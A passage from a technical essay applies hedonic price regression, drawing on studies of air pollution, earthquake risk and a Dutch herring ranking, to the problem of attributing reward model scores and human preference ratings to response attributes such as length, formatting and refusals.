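This slope equals the value a buyer places on an extra unit of the attribute only at the quality that buyer chooses. In one of Rosen's worked cases, each buyer places the same value on every extra unit of quality, yet the price schedule curves upward because buyers differ. Suppose a product of quality $z$ costs $z^2/2$ thousand dollars. Ann values each unit of quality at $2,000 and Bob values each at $4,000. Both keep buying quality until a little more would cost more than it is worth to them, so Ann buys two units for $2,000 and Bob buys four units for $8,000.

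An economist who compares these two sales will find that quality costs $3,000 per unit, which matches neither buyer's valuation. Ann would pay only $4,000 for the two extra units that Bob has, although they cost $6,000 on the market. The slope at the exact product Ann bought equals her valuation of a little more quality, but it can't be used to infer Bob's.

Sellers add quality until adding more would cost them more than it brings in, so the slope of the price schedule at each sale also equals the seller's marginal cost. Rosen calls the schedule a joint envelope, a curve that touches each buyer's willingness to pay and each seller's asking price where the two trade. Many different mixtures of tastes and costs can produce the same envelope. But if all buyers are alike, the schedule traces out their common willingness to pay, and if all sellers are alike, it traces out their common asking price.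 In general, Rosen concludes, price data "contain less information than is commonly supposed".

Rosen proposed recovering tastes in a second step by relating the estimated slopes to facts about buyers and sellers, such as income and production costs. Critics undermined this step in the 1980s, as Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues (2014) recount in *Single Market Nonparametric Identification of Multi-Attribute Hedonic Equilibrium Models*. For years economists generally believed that recovering tastes required data from several markets. Later work showed that one market can be enough if the analyst makes assumptions about the form of people's preferences, and Chernozhukov and colleagues extend this to goods with several attributes. Their method still requires the analyst to specify in advance how buyers' unobserved tastes are distributed. None of this helps with omitted attributes, because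 the second step starts from the estimated slopes, and errors in those slopes carry over to the estimated tastes.

### Air pollution and house prices

Estimates of the value of clean air show how badly wrong the slopes can be. *Does Air Quality Matter?*, a 1998 working paper by Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone, reviews 37 studies that compared different places at one time. In these studies, house prices were only 0.05% to 0.10% higher for each unit less of suspended particulates. At the median estimate, improving the air from Pittsburgh's 1970 level to Santa Barbara's would have added $1,500 to the value of a home.

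Omitted attributes are a plausible reason for such low numbers. Places with more particulates tended to have higher incomes, better-educated residents and denser populations, all of which can raise house prices. A regression that measures these attributes imperfectly will make dirty air look less harmful than it is, just as leaving out correctness made confidence look desirable in the earlier example.

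Comparing the same counties over time controls for their permanent differences but not for local booms and slumps. When a factory closes, the air gets cleaner, but jobs disappear and house prices fall. Chay and Greenstone found that this kind of comparison gave a result they call "perverse" for the 1980s, in which house prices appeared to fall as the air improved.

They addressed this by using changes in pollution that came from federal regulation. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 and 1977, the Environmental Protection Agency classified each county by whether its pollution exceeded a national ceiling. Polluters in counties above the ceiling, known as nonattainment counties, faced much stricter rules. In the 1970s, particulates fell by 7 to 10 units more in these counties than elsewhere, and house prices rose by about 5% more. In the 1980s, the differences were 4 to 5 units and about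 4%.

Economists call the regulatory status an instrumental variable, meaning a variable that shifts the attribute of interest and is related to the outcome only through it. If that assumption holds, the effect of pollution is the extra change in price divided by the extra change in pollution. This rough division gives 0.5% to 0.7% per unit for the 1970s and 0.8% to 1% for the 1980s. Chay and Greenstone's full estimates are about 0.7% to 1.5%, which they describe as about ten times the largest conventional estimates and much more stable when they changed the other variables in the regression.

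The assumption may not hold, because other work by Greenstone found that the same rules reduced manufacturing employment and investment in nonattainment counties. Lost jobs would lower house prices, so this problem would make the estimates too low. The economies of counties above the ceiling might also have been changing differently for unrelated reasons. Because the cutoff is sharp, economists can reduce this second problem by comparing counties just above the ceiling with counties just below it, which should otherwise be similar.

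In the published version of *Does air quality matter?*, Chay and Greenstone (2005) associate the improvement in air quality with a gain of about $45 billion in housing values. They also report signs that people who mind pollution less sort into dirtier places. If people sort this way, the price response in one group of counties may not apply to another, even if no omitted attribute distorts it.

Sullivan (2016), in *The True Cost of Air Pollution*, argues that the new design and others like it "haven't helped" to explain why clean air seems so cheap when house prices respond strongly to crime and school funding. Sullivan puts the willingness to pay implied by Chay and Greenstone's published estimates at $191, compared with $233 to $260 in a 1995 survey of the older literature. The 1998 working paper took a much lower figure from the same survey, a median of $22.40 in 1982–84 dollars. How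 much the instrument raised the estimate depends partly on which summary of the older studies is used. The evidence that ordinary comparisons gave unstable estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign, doesn't depend on that choice.

### Controlling for area in Christchurch

Most analysts have no instrument, so they try to control for location instead. A regression can give each area its own baseline, just as a within-prompt comparison gives each prompt its own baseline. Using smaller areas removes more of the influence of omitted attributes but leaves less variation in the attribute of interest.

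Mendoza, Dunker and Reale (2023) faced this trade-off in *Changes in Risk Appreciation, and Short Memory of House Buyers*, a study of Christchurch, New Zealand, where a major earthquake in 2011 damaged many homes. Authorities classify the city's land by how likely the soil is to liquefy in another earthquake, which means losing its firmness and damaging the buildings on it. The researchers wanted to know how much less buyers paid for houses on riskier land. They controlled for the size, age and condition of the house, distances to the city center and schools, school zones, an index of neighborhood deprivation, and the city ward.

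The table shows the estimated discounts relative to the safest land. It also shows how much of the variation in log prices the regression explained when the areas were wards and when they were suburbs, which are much smaller.

| Period | Sales | Discount, medium risk | Discount, high risk | $R^2$ with wards | $R^2$ with suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | 349 | 11.9% | 21.9% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
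| 2019–2020 | 1,091 | 2.1% (not significant) | 4.5% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 2020–2021 | 1,510 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Suburbs explain prices better than wards in every period, but Mendoza and colleagues kept the wards because suburb and land category overlapped so much that the suburb baselines masked the effect of risk. In 2020–2021, all 66 houses in the suburb of Avonhead stood on the safest land, and none of the 76 in Halswell did. With a baseline for each suburb, only suburbs with houses on both the safest land and riskier land help to estimate the discount relative to the safest land. There were five such suburbs, and they contained about 230 of the 1,510 sales.

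This is a reasonable argument for wards, but if houses on risky land were cheaper for some other reason, such as a suburb's reputation, suburb baselines would also remove the discount, and that would be correct. The standard errors help to tell the two situations apart. A small estimate with a small standard error suggests that the discount came from the suburb, not the risk. If the standard error is large, the data can't distinguish them. Keeping the coarser wards makes the estimate more precise, but only by assuming that the other controls capture everything else about a suburb that affects prices.

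The change over time is also hard to interpret. The high-risk discount fell from 21.9% to 4.5% in the years after the earthquake, and Mendoza and colleagues suggest that buyers came to care less about the risk. They are more cautious about 2020–2021, when demand exceeded supply and a new market equilibrium could have changed implicit prices even if tastes stayed the same. The 21.9% estimate, for 2014–2015, also depends on how the regression treats inflation. It dropped to about 14% when they used sale prices with a baseline for each quarter instead of prices deflated by an index.

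In the same study, each additional bedroom lowered the price by about 4.5% in 2020–2021. The regression holds floor area fixed, so an extra bedroom means smaller rooms. Similarly, in a regression of reward model scores that controls for response length, an extra list item leaves fewer words for each of the others, so a negative weight on list items wouldn't show that the reward model penalizes lists.

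### Comparing houses across a boundary

School quality presents the same difficulty as land risk, because good schools tend to be in expensive neighborhoods. Mendoza and colleagues estimated that in 2019–2020, houses in the combined zone for Christchurch Girls' and Boys' High Schools cost 56.5% more than similar houses outside the five zones they studied. Buyers probably pay some of that premium for the neighborhood rather than the schools, since wards are large and a deprivation index captures only part of what makes a street desirable.

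A narrower comparison is between houses on either side of a school attendance boundary. Houses a few streets apart share shops, parks and commuting times, but the children living in them go to different schools. In 1999 the economist Sandra Black made this comparison for elementary schools in the Boston suburbs, using boundaries within the same school district. Buyers paid more for schools with higher test scores, but the premium was considerably smaller than an ordinary hedonic regression suggested.

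Comparing houses on either side of a school boundary works because school assignment changes abruptly at the line while most other attributes change gradually. In the Christchurch suburbs, by contrast, land risk often hardly varied. A boundary comparison can still be biased if families who care most about schools move to the side with the better school and renovate their homes, or if the line follows a main road or river. It also describes only houses near boundaries, which may not be typical.

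### Curved price schedules and missing attributes

Rosen saw no reason for the relationship between price and attributes to be linear. Competition would make it linear if buyers could take products apart and recombine them, but two six-foot cars are no substitute for one twelve-foot car. This suggests adding squares and interactions of the attributes to the regression, but those extra terms can make the estimates worse when attributes are missing.

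Suppose floor area $A$ is standardized and symmetric around its mean, and an extra standard deviation of area adds one unit to the price of any house. Neighborhood quality also affects the price, but the analyst has no measure of it. The best neighborhoods contain many small apartments and many large villas, so neighborhood quality adds $A^2/2$ to the price on average. The analyst therefore sees prices that follow

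$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid A] = A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2.$$

A straight-line regression correctly gives area a weight of 1, because area is symmetrically distributed and the squared term is therefore uncorrelated with it. A regression with a squared term fits the curve perfectly but estimates the implicit price of area as $1 + A$, where $A$ is area in standard deviations from the average. This estimate is 3 for a house two standard deviations larger than average and −1 for one two standard deviations smaller, as though buyers would pay for less space.

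Now suppose that neighborhoods don't matter and that floor area contributes $A + A^2/2$ to the price. The analyst sees the same average price at every floor area, but this time the curved regression is right and the straight line is wrong for every house except the average one. The analyst cannot distinguish the two cases using only prices and floor areas. The curve fits better in both, so its better fit isn't evidence for either.

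Simulations of housing markets have led to similar conclusions. Economists can calculate the true implicit prices in a simulated market and check regression estimates against them. When Maureen Cropper, Leland Deck and Kenneth McConnell did this in 1988, flexible forms performed well if the regression included every attribute, but simpler forms did better if some attributes were missing or had only proxies. In 2010, Nicolai Kuminoff, Christopher Parmeter and Jaren Pope ran simulations with omitted attributes and added area baselines to the regressions. In these simulations, flexible forms were more accurate than the usual linear ones. The example above helps to explain the difference. Once area baselines account for neighborhood quality, the squared term no longer picks up that omitted attribute and can capture the real curve.

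### The Dutch herring dispute

A reward score comes from a single rater, so a closer parallel than house prices, which come from many buyers and sellers, is a dispute over a Dutch newspaper's annual herring ranking. Economists and statisticians tried to work out what a small panel of experts was rewarding. Each year, the Rotterdam newspaper *Algemeen Dagblad* sent the same three tasters to fish shops and market stalls around the country. They scored the herring from 0 to 10 and recorded attributes such as temperature, ripeness and how well the seller had cleaned the fish. A place in the top ten was very valuable to a seller. One of the tasters also consulted for Atlantic, a wholesaler that supplied some of the outlets.

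*Pitfalls of amateur regression* (Gao and Gill, 2022) describes how the economist Ben Vollaard regressed 292 scores from 2016 and 2017 on the recorded attributes. Outlets more than 30 kilometers from Rotterdam scored about a third of a point lower than their attributes predicted, which Vollaard took as a sign of regional bias. A second paper examined Atlantic, whose outlets averaged about 3.5 points more than the others. The regression attributed roughly half of this gap to the attributes that Vollaard considered subjective, mainly ripeness and cleaning, and he presented that half as an advantage of almost two points from favoritism. The story reached the international press, and the newspaper suspended the test.

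Gao and Gill reject the inference that subjectivity implies favoritism. Whether a herring still has bones and fins, or has gone rancid, is mostly a matter of fact, so Atlantic's outlets may have served better fish. The regression can't show which explanation is right. If the tasters favored Atlantic, they may have rated its fish as riper and cleaner than it was, and controlling for those ratings would hide the favoritism. But leaving the ratings out would count every real difference in ripeness as favoritism. The same problem arises when one language model rates all the attributes of a response, except that the tasters gave both the scores and the attribute ratings.

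A later paper by Vollaard and Jan van Ours controlled for the tasters' written impressions of the fish and still found an advantage of about a third of a point. To call this favoritism, they had to assume that the written ratings and comments fully captured the tasters' view of quality. Gao and Gill object that an outlet's overall score could also reflect the place and the service. They found that the advantage became very unstable once they modeled location in more detail.

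The effects of place and time were the hardest to separate from the supplier's. The test began around Rotterdam and slowly spread across the country, so new entrants tended to come from farther away, and they often did badly on their first attempt. The previous year's best outlets, several of them supplied by Atlantic, were encouraged to return. Most of the outlets Atlantic supplied were near Rotterdam and The Hague. A fair number were far to the east, but these usually didn't score very high. A high-scoring Atlantic outlet was therefore likely to be close to the coast, experienced in the test and in a region with a strong herring tradition, and any of these could account for its score.

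Gao and Gill report a condition number of about 929 for Vollaard's regression. It measures how strongly small changes in the data can affect the coefficients, and a common rule of thumb treats values above 30 as a sign of serious collinearity. But the number also depends on units, and the regression included weight in grams alongside variables that were only zero or one, so part of the 929 could come from scale alone. The instability of the results is more convincing evidence of collinearity. Dutch graders write "9-" for a score just short of 9, and the statistical significance of supplier and distance depended heavily on whether the analyst subtracted 0.1 or 0.01 for the minus sign.

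Gao and Gill also reweighted the other outlets to resemble Atlantic's. Atlantic's advantage was somewhat significant at first but lost significance when they added a variable for outlets that appeared in both years. That control is questionable because the newspaper tried to bring back each year's top ten, so returning was partly a result of an earlier high score. If favoritism produced that score, controlling for the return would remove some of favoritism's effect.

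Neither side's regressions settle whether there was favoritism. Even the list of outlets that Atlantic supplied changed twice during the dispute, and Gill had a conflict of interest because a law firm had paid him for a report on Vollaard's analysis. Hiding the supplier is a direct way to test for favoritism, and a newspaper in Leiden later organized such a test. A new panel tasted herring from every outlet at one location without knowing where it came from.

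### What carries over to reward models

Omitted attributes bias estimates for reward scores the same way they do for prices, and in both cases they can make an attribute's estimated effect look curved. If an analyst adds a squared term for length and finds that very long answers lose points, the cause might be length itself or, if the longest answers are also the most repetitive, repetition.

The trade-off in Christchurch also arises whenever an analyst gives each group of responses its own baseline, as Chen and colleagues did for each language model. If two of twenty models had written nearly all the confident answers, those baselines would remove most of the variation in confidence. Before interpreting a small weight, an analyst should count the groups that contain both confident and unconfident responses, as one can count the suburbs with more than one land category.

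The herring dispute shows the risk of labeling whatever a regression leaves unexplained. Suppose a reward model scores one company's responses half a point higher after controlling for a dozen attributes. The company's identity can affect the score only through the text, so the half point must come from something in the words that the controls missed, perhaps a recognizable style or better answers. The gap alone therefore doesn't establish favoritism toward that company.

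Most of Rosen's theory of the market does not apply to reward models, which have no buyers who sort themselves among products and no sellers whose costs affect the price. The implicit price of a garden can rise because more people want gardens, but when a model scores one response at a time, the score doesn't depend on which other responses exist. The envelope problem therefore disappears, because an exact measurement of how the score changes with an attribute would describe the reward model itself, with no mixture of tastes and costs to separate. The human choices behind the training data did come from people with different tastes, but recovering those tastes is a different task from explaining the score.

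Rosen assumed that all buyers see the same amount of each attribute in a product. This is roughly true of a house's floor area, which buyers and economists can measure in the same way. The assumption is much less safe for a response's thoroughness, because a language-model judge's rating may not match what the reward model responds to.

The most useful difference from housing is that anyone with access to a reward model can score the same response before and after an edit, such as deleting a closing summary or making a hedged sentence more confident. Economists cannot observe what the same house would sell for on the same day with both clean and dirty air, so Chay and Greenstone relied on a change in federal law to approximate that comparison. An analyst using a reward model still has to make sure that the edit changes only the intended attribute, but does not have to find two different responses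 that are alike in every other way.

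## Regressions on observed ratings and reward scores

Most published decompositions of AI responses explain what people or language-model judges preferred. Fewer explain reward model scores. Reber and colleagues compare average scores, but only as a naive baseline for their rewriting experiments. The studies of human preferences are still relevant to reward models, which learn from the same kind of data.

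### Length, formatting and refusals in PRISM

Chen and colleagues analyzed human ratings, so their weights describe the participants in PRISM, not a reward model. Length had the largest of the twelve weights, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation. Similarity to the prompt had a weight of 3.69, lists and headings 1.93, coherence 1.58, and refusals and disclaimers −2.14. For comparison, a participant's highest and lowest ratings in one conversation typically differed by 52 points.

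Seven of the twelve attributes were text proxies for qualities that PRISM's survey asked about, such as creativity and safety. The other five, including length, formatting and refusal language, had no counterpart in the survey. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the within-conversation variation in ratings that each regression explains.

| Included in the regression | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Baselines for model and screen position | 0.195 |
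| Baselines and the seven text proxies | 0.226 |
| Baselines and the other five attributes | 0.231 |
| Baselines and all twelve attributes | 0.256 |

All twelve attributes together add 0.061 to the $R^2$ of the baselines. Dropping the seven proxies from the full regression lowers $R^2$ by 0.025, and dropping the other five attributes lowers it by 0.030. Either group can explain the remaining 0.006 without the other, so the two groups overlap very little in what they explain. This is reassuring about collinearity between the groups, but it doesn't measure collinearity within a group, such as between length and lists.

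The baselines account for about three quarters of the explained variation. A language model's baseline captures everything its responses have in common, including their usual accuracy, tone and length. Because the baselines enter the regression first, their share includes any variation that the twelve attributes could also explain. The small increases in $R^2$ are therefore not evidence that length or formatting matters little to people.

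The other 74% of the variation comes partly from differences in taste, ratings that would change on another day, and attributes missing from the regression. The most important missing attribute is factual correctness, which a count of numbers and capitalized words measures poorly. If the longer of two answers was also more accurate or covered more of the question, part of the 5.56 points is due to accuracy or coverage.

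Later in each conversation, participants rated pairs of responses from a single model. Length still had a positive weight in these comparisons, so its association with ratings isn't only due to better models writing longer answers. However, its weight fell to 1.84, and the weights on prompt similarity, coherence and refusals fell to between 30% and 53% of their earlier values. All four weights probably fell at least partly because two answers from one model are more alike and get more similar ratings.

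The length weight also depends on the prompts and the participants. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics and rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. To compare participants, Chen and colleagues divided each person's ratings by how much those ratings usually varied. On that scale, the weight averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. If the individual weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers.

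These weights measure only how attributes are associated with human ratings. They are not counterfactual effects, because the regression omits correctness and coverage, and they can't predict what a policy will write, because the ratings are of other models' responses.

### What the text proxies measured

After each conversation, participants rated the response they had chosen on the seven qualities from the survey. To check whether each text proxy tracked the quality it was supposed to measure, Chen and colleagues regressed the rating of each quality on the differences between the chosen response and the alternatives in all twelve attributes. The table gives standardized associations.

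| Perceived quality | Text proxy | Association with its proxy | Strongest association with any attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.02 | Refusal language, −0.04 |
| Creative | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 | Lists and headings, 0.06 |
| Well written and coherent | Absence of cut-offs and repetition | 0.09 | The proxy itself, 0.09 |
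| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalized words | 0.01 | Length, 0.09 |
| Covers several viewpoints | Phrases that mark viewpoints | 0.08 | Length, 0.09 |
| Safe | Cautionary phrases | −0.01 | Coherence, 0.04 |
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 | Lists and headings, 0.07 |

Only two proxies were clearly associated with the quality they were meant to measure. Most of these associations would probably be stronger if participants had also rated the responses they rejected, because ratings of the chosen responses cluster near the top of the scale. But this clustering affects all the attributes, so it doesn't explain why length tracked perceived factuality so much better than the proxy for factuality did.

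The weight of 3.69 on similarity to the prompt is therefore hard to interpret. An analyst who labeled that attribute "helpfulness" would report that participants rewarded helpfulness strongly, even though the measure was almost unrelated to how helpful they found the response. The near-zero weight on cautionary phrases likewise doesn't show that people are indifferent to safety.

### Ratings that measure one thing under several names

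Asking people to rate the attributes directly avoids weak text proxies, but the ratings may be too closely correlated to separate. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) showed 117 people anonymous answers from four language models. Participants rated the answers from 1 to 7 on clarity, tone, conciseness, prose quality and originality, then each chose a model and bid up to $15 for access to it. Karim averaged the ratings of clarity, tone and conciseness into a functional index and the other two into an aesthetic index, and regressed the bids on the two indices, following Rosen's framework.

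One extra point on the aesthetic index went with a bid $0.52 higher, and one extra point on the functional index with a bid $0.33 lower. Both standard errors were above $0.60, so neither weight is distinguishable from zero. The two indices were correlated at 0.743. Karim also computed the weighted combination of the five ratings that captures the most variation. It accounted for 63.2% of the variation, and clarity and prose quality contributed almost equally to it, with loadings of 0.449 and 0.476. People who found an answer clear mostly found it well written too. The data therefore contain little information about what better prose is worth when clarity stays the same.

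Karim tried to solve the problem by replacing the aesthetic index with the part of it that the functional index doesn't predict. Its weight stayed at 0.517, as it had to by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, but Karim takes this as confirmation that style alone has no market value. The weight on the functional index rose from −0.329 to 0.068 because the variation the two indices share was now attributed entirely to that index.

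The sum of the original weights is more informative. An answer one point better on both indices was associated with a bid about $0.19 higher, but the published figures imply a standard error of roughly $0.48, so the study couldn't detect an effect of overall quality either. The bids were hypothetical, since Karim never carried out the purchases. Each participant made only one bid, so the regression compares different people, and people who give high ratings don't necessarily make high bids.

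Karim concludes that users see a single dimension of quality. The data don't establish this, because more than a third of the variation lies outside the shared combination, and clear texts may in fact be better written. At most, the regression can show whether people who rate answers highly also bid more, not how much they would pay for clarity and prose separately.

### Reward models with named scores

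ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, calculates 19 scores with names such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. A small additional network weights these scores according to the prompt and combines them into a final score. ArmoRM's developers found that most of the scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from the others to compensate. Confounding can therefore be a problem even when a model appears to provide a decomposition without a regression.

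The named scores are also correlated with each other. In an informal check on 1,600 responses from hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, the rank correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.86 between safety and honesty. In a regression of the final score on helpfulness and correctness, a correlation of 0.94 would give a variance inflation factor of roughly nine.

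ArmoRM calculates each score with a separate formula, and the formulas have little in common. The scores are still correlated because all the formulas use the same internal representation of the response, in which the relevant quantities tend to rise and fall together. The scores therefore may not measure separate attributes, even though their formulas are separate.

The same check used 200 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as clearly different in helpfulness but similar in correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM's helpfulness score favored the more helpful response in 67% of the pairs, and its safety score did so in 71%, a difference within sampling error. Still, a score that measured only safety should have favored the more helpful response in about 50% of the pairs, unless the more helpful responses also happened to be safer. The labels have some meaning,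 because in pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, the verbosity score favored the more verbose response 95% of the time.

The weights inside ArmoRM show how the final score depends on the 19 named scores. They don't show how it depends on the attributes that the scores are named after. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make a related objection, that each named score in such a model remains opaque. They built a reward model called SARM around a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a few active features out of a very long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. SARM's score is a weighted sum of the features,

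$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its weight. In the larger version, $M$ is about 65,000, and at most 192 features are active for any response.

Anyone can read these weights off the model, and omitted-attribute bias can't affect them because nothing outside the sum contributes to the score. The meaning of the features is less certain, because a language model wrote their descriptions after reading passages that activate them. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Calculations and programming". Its weight gives the effect of changing that one number inside the network, not the counterfactual effect of adding a calculation to a response, which would probably change many other features too.

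### Attributes discovered in preference data

Analysts can also use sparse autoencoders to find attributes they wouldn't have thought to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this with seven preference datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They converted the two responses in each pair into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. For each dataset, they trained an autoencoder to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of them active in any pair. A language model then described each feature, and they kept a description only if it predicted the feature's activity in 300 other pairs.

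The last step was a logistic regression of people's choices on one feature and the difference in word count. Movva and colleagues report each weight as a change in how often a response wins. In data from LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, formatting with headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, the preference data used to check ArmoRM, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points.

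Each regression contains only one feature and length, so the feature's weight includes the effects of anything else correlated with it. In the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked, so the omitted attribute was relevance. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left.

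This makes the 34 points a poor estimate of how much mentioning sustainability would hurt a response about, say, recycling. The figure is still useful as a warning, because a reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability in any context. Movva and colleagues point out that features "need not be causal in order for models to learn them".

Correctness is also missing. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because correctness might dominate people's choices there and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since travel advice can also contain factual errors.

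Movva and colleagues tested some of their results against other explanations. LMArena users tended to vote against responses that avoided sexual content, which could have been part of a general dislike of refusals. But the preference remained after they controlled for the refusal feature, and after they dropped every pair containing an explicit refusal. They also put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions, and 47 of the 50 stayed statistically significant. So most of the features carry some information of their own, although the size of a feature's weight could still change a lot.

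The features leave out more in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the features with those of a reward model trained on the same choices, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On LMArena the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, though a high score doesn't rule out confounding. On HH-RLHF the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the features didn't capture most of what made those choices predictable.

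In one experiment, Movva and colleagues went beyond regression. They reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. So the feature identifies pairs that affect what a reward model learns. But reversing a choice also reverses the training signal from every other difference between the two responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of refusing. It also didn't test what a trained policy would write.

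### Length and style controls in leaderboards

Leaderboards that rank language models use attribute weights to remove the influence of length and formatting from the ranking. On AlpacaEval, a language model judges whether a model's answers to 805 instructions are better than those of a reference model, and longer answers tended to win. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version. They fitted a logistic regression of the judge's choice on the competing models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then recalculated each model's win rate with the length difference set to zero. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) write in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that the adjusted win rate changes less than the original when a model gives concise or verbose answers, and that it agrees better with human preferences.

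LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in the same year. The method extends the Bradley–Terry model so that a model's chance of winning depends on the two models' strengths and on differences between their answers in length, headings, lists and bold type. Length had by far the largest weight. Leaving length out of the regression made the formatting weights much larger, as one would expect when formatted answers also tend to be longer. The website made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

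Those formatting weights were small, yet Movva and colleagues found 19 points for formatting on the same site. Their regressions control for length but not for the models' strengths, so if stronger models use more formatting, the 19 points include part of those models' general advantage. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two analyses also differ in other ways, such as the period they cover and the removal of prompts with objective answers.

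Controlling for style can also remove real quality. Suppose voters care only about thoroughness, and model A's answers are one standard deviation more thorough than model B's and 0.8 standard deviations longer. Suppose also that for each model, an answer one standard deviation longer is 0.7 standard deviations more thorough. The regression then gives length a weight of 0.7, measured in units of thoroughness. The adjustment subtracts $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ from A's lead and leaves 0.44, even though the whole lead came from thoroughness.

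The adjusted ranking is meant to estimate which model would win if the models' answers had the same length and formatting. This estimate is valid only if nothing else that voters care about varies with style. The style weights show which style features are associated with winning votes after controlling for the models' strengths.

Hu and colleagues tried to find out why judges like longer answers. They assume that an answer's quality is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency, and is independent of length by definition. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with length. They measure it by how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

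They tested this by changing the instructions to GPT-4 and having GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with its usual ones. Detailed answers won more often than usual ones, and concise answers less often. Instructions to be biased, illogical or toxic lowered the win rate even though the information mass stayed about the same. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length but lowered the win rate to below 50%.

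The pasted answers show that this judge doesn't simply count words. Length may still have its own effect, because the judge might reward length but penalize repetition even more. The experiments also don't test whether the two parts are additive, which would require varying them separately and together. Their results are closer to counterfactual effects than regression weights are, but they measure the effect of asking for detail, which may change many things besides the amount of information.

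Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They tested models this way before and after direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. Training improved the win rate with or without length matching, but the gain was smaller with it. However, they say that length affects the win rate mainly through the amount of information in an answer, which they count as part of quality. Some of the gain that disappears when the lengths match may therefore be a real improvement in the answers.

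## How far better controls and sensitivity bounds can go

An analyst with a set of scored responses can try to remove confounding without editing the responses. They can compare more closely matched responses, stabilize the regression with a penalty, or calculate how much confounding it would take to overturn a weight. These methods help with different parts of the problem, but none of them supplies an attribute that nobody measured.

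### Comparing responses to the same prompt

A within-prompt comparison removes whatever the responses to a prompt share, but attributes that vary together within a prompt are still confounded. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, discuss the same problem in a study of whether civilians in Darfur, Sudan, who were injured in attacks on their villages had different attitudes toward peace. The study gave each village its own baseline because the attackers seemed to strike indiscriminately within a village. But bombs may have hit the center of a village more often than the edge, and people in the center may have had different attitudes anyway. Village baselines can't remove that difference, just as prompt baselines can't remove the tendency of longer answers to cover more.

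Within-prompt comparison can increase the bias from an omitted attribute. Suppose thoroughness has a weight of 1, length has a weight of 0, and half of the variance in length lies between prompts. Differences in length between prompts come mostly from the task, since a request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a definition, so each extra unit of length comes with only 0.1 units of thoroughness. Among answers to the same prompt, each extra unit of length comes with 0.7 units of thoroughness. If the analyst leaves out thoroughness, a regression that pools all prompts estimates the weight of length as 0.4, the average of 0.1 and 0.7, while a within-prompt regression estimates it as 0.7. Pooling would still be the worse choice if the prompt offsets were large and related to length.

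Prompt baselines also make noisy controls less reliable. If a thoroughness rating has a reliability of 0.8 and half of the true variation in thoroughness lies between prompts, the baselines remove that half but leave the rating errors, because those vary from response to response. True variation then makes up 0.4 of the remaining 0.6, so the reliability falls to 0.67. If length also loses half of its variance and still correlates with thoroughness at 0.7, controlling for the rating leaves length with a false weight of 0.35, compared with 0.23 without the baselines.

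### Penalized regression and shared credit

When attributes are highly correlated, analysts often turn to penalized regression. Ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced in 1970, adds a penalty on the squared weights to the usual squared error. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, penalizes their absolute values:

$$\text{ridge: } \mathbb{E}\big[(r - b^\top \Phi)^2\big] + \lambda \sum_k b_k^2, \qquad \text{lasso: } \mathbb{E}\big[(r - b^\top \Phi)^2\big] + \lambda \sum_k |b_k|.$$

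A larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights $b_k$ closer to zero. Analysts usually choose the value that gives the best predictions on new responses, but those predictions can be accurate even when the weights divide credit incorrectly among the attributes.

In the earlier case, length and thoroughness correlate at 0.95 and only thoroughness affects the score, with a weight of 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, ridge gives thoroughness 0.64 and length 0.31, even in an unlimited sample. The weights add up to 0.95, close to the correct 1, and the predictions lose only about 1% of the variance that the attributes explain. But about a third of the weight goes to length, which doesn't affect the score, because ridge penalizes squared weights and so favors two medium weights over one large one. If the two attributes were identical, ridge would split the weight equally, whichever of them affected the score.

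The lasso tends to keep the best predictor and drop the others, rather than evening out the weights. With perfect measurement, it would keep thoroughness here. But a thoroughness rating with a reliability of 0.8 correlates at 0.89 with the score's thoroughness component, while length correlates with that component at 0.95. So a lasso with a penalty strong enough to keep only one attribute will keep length.

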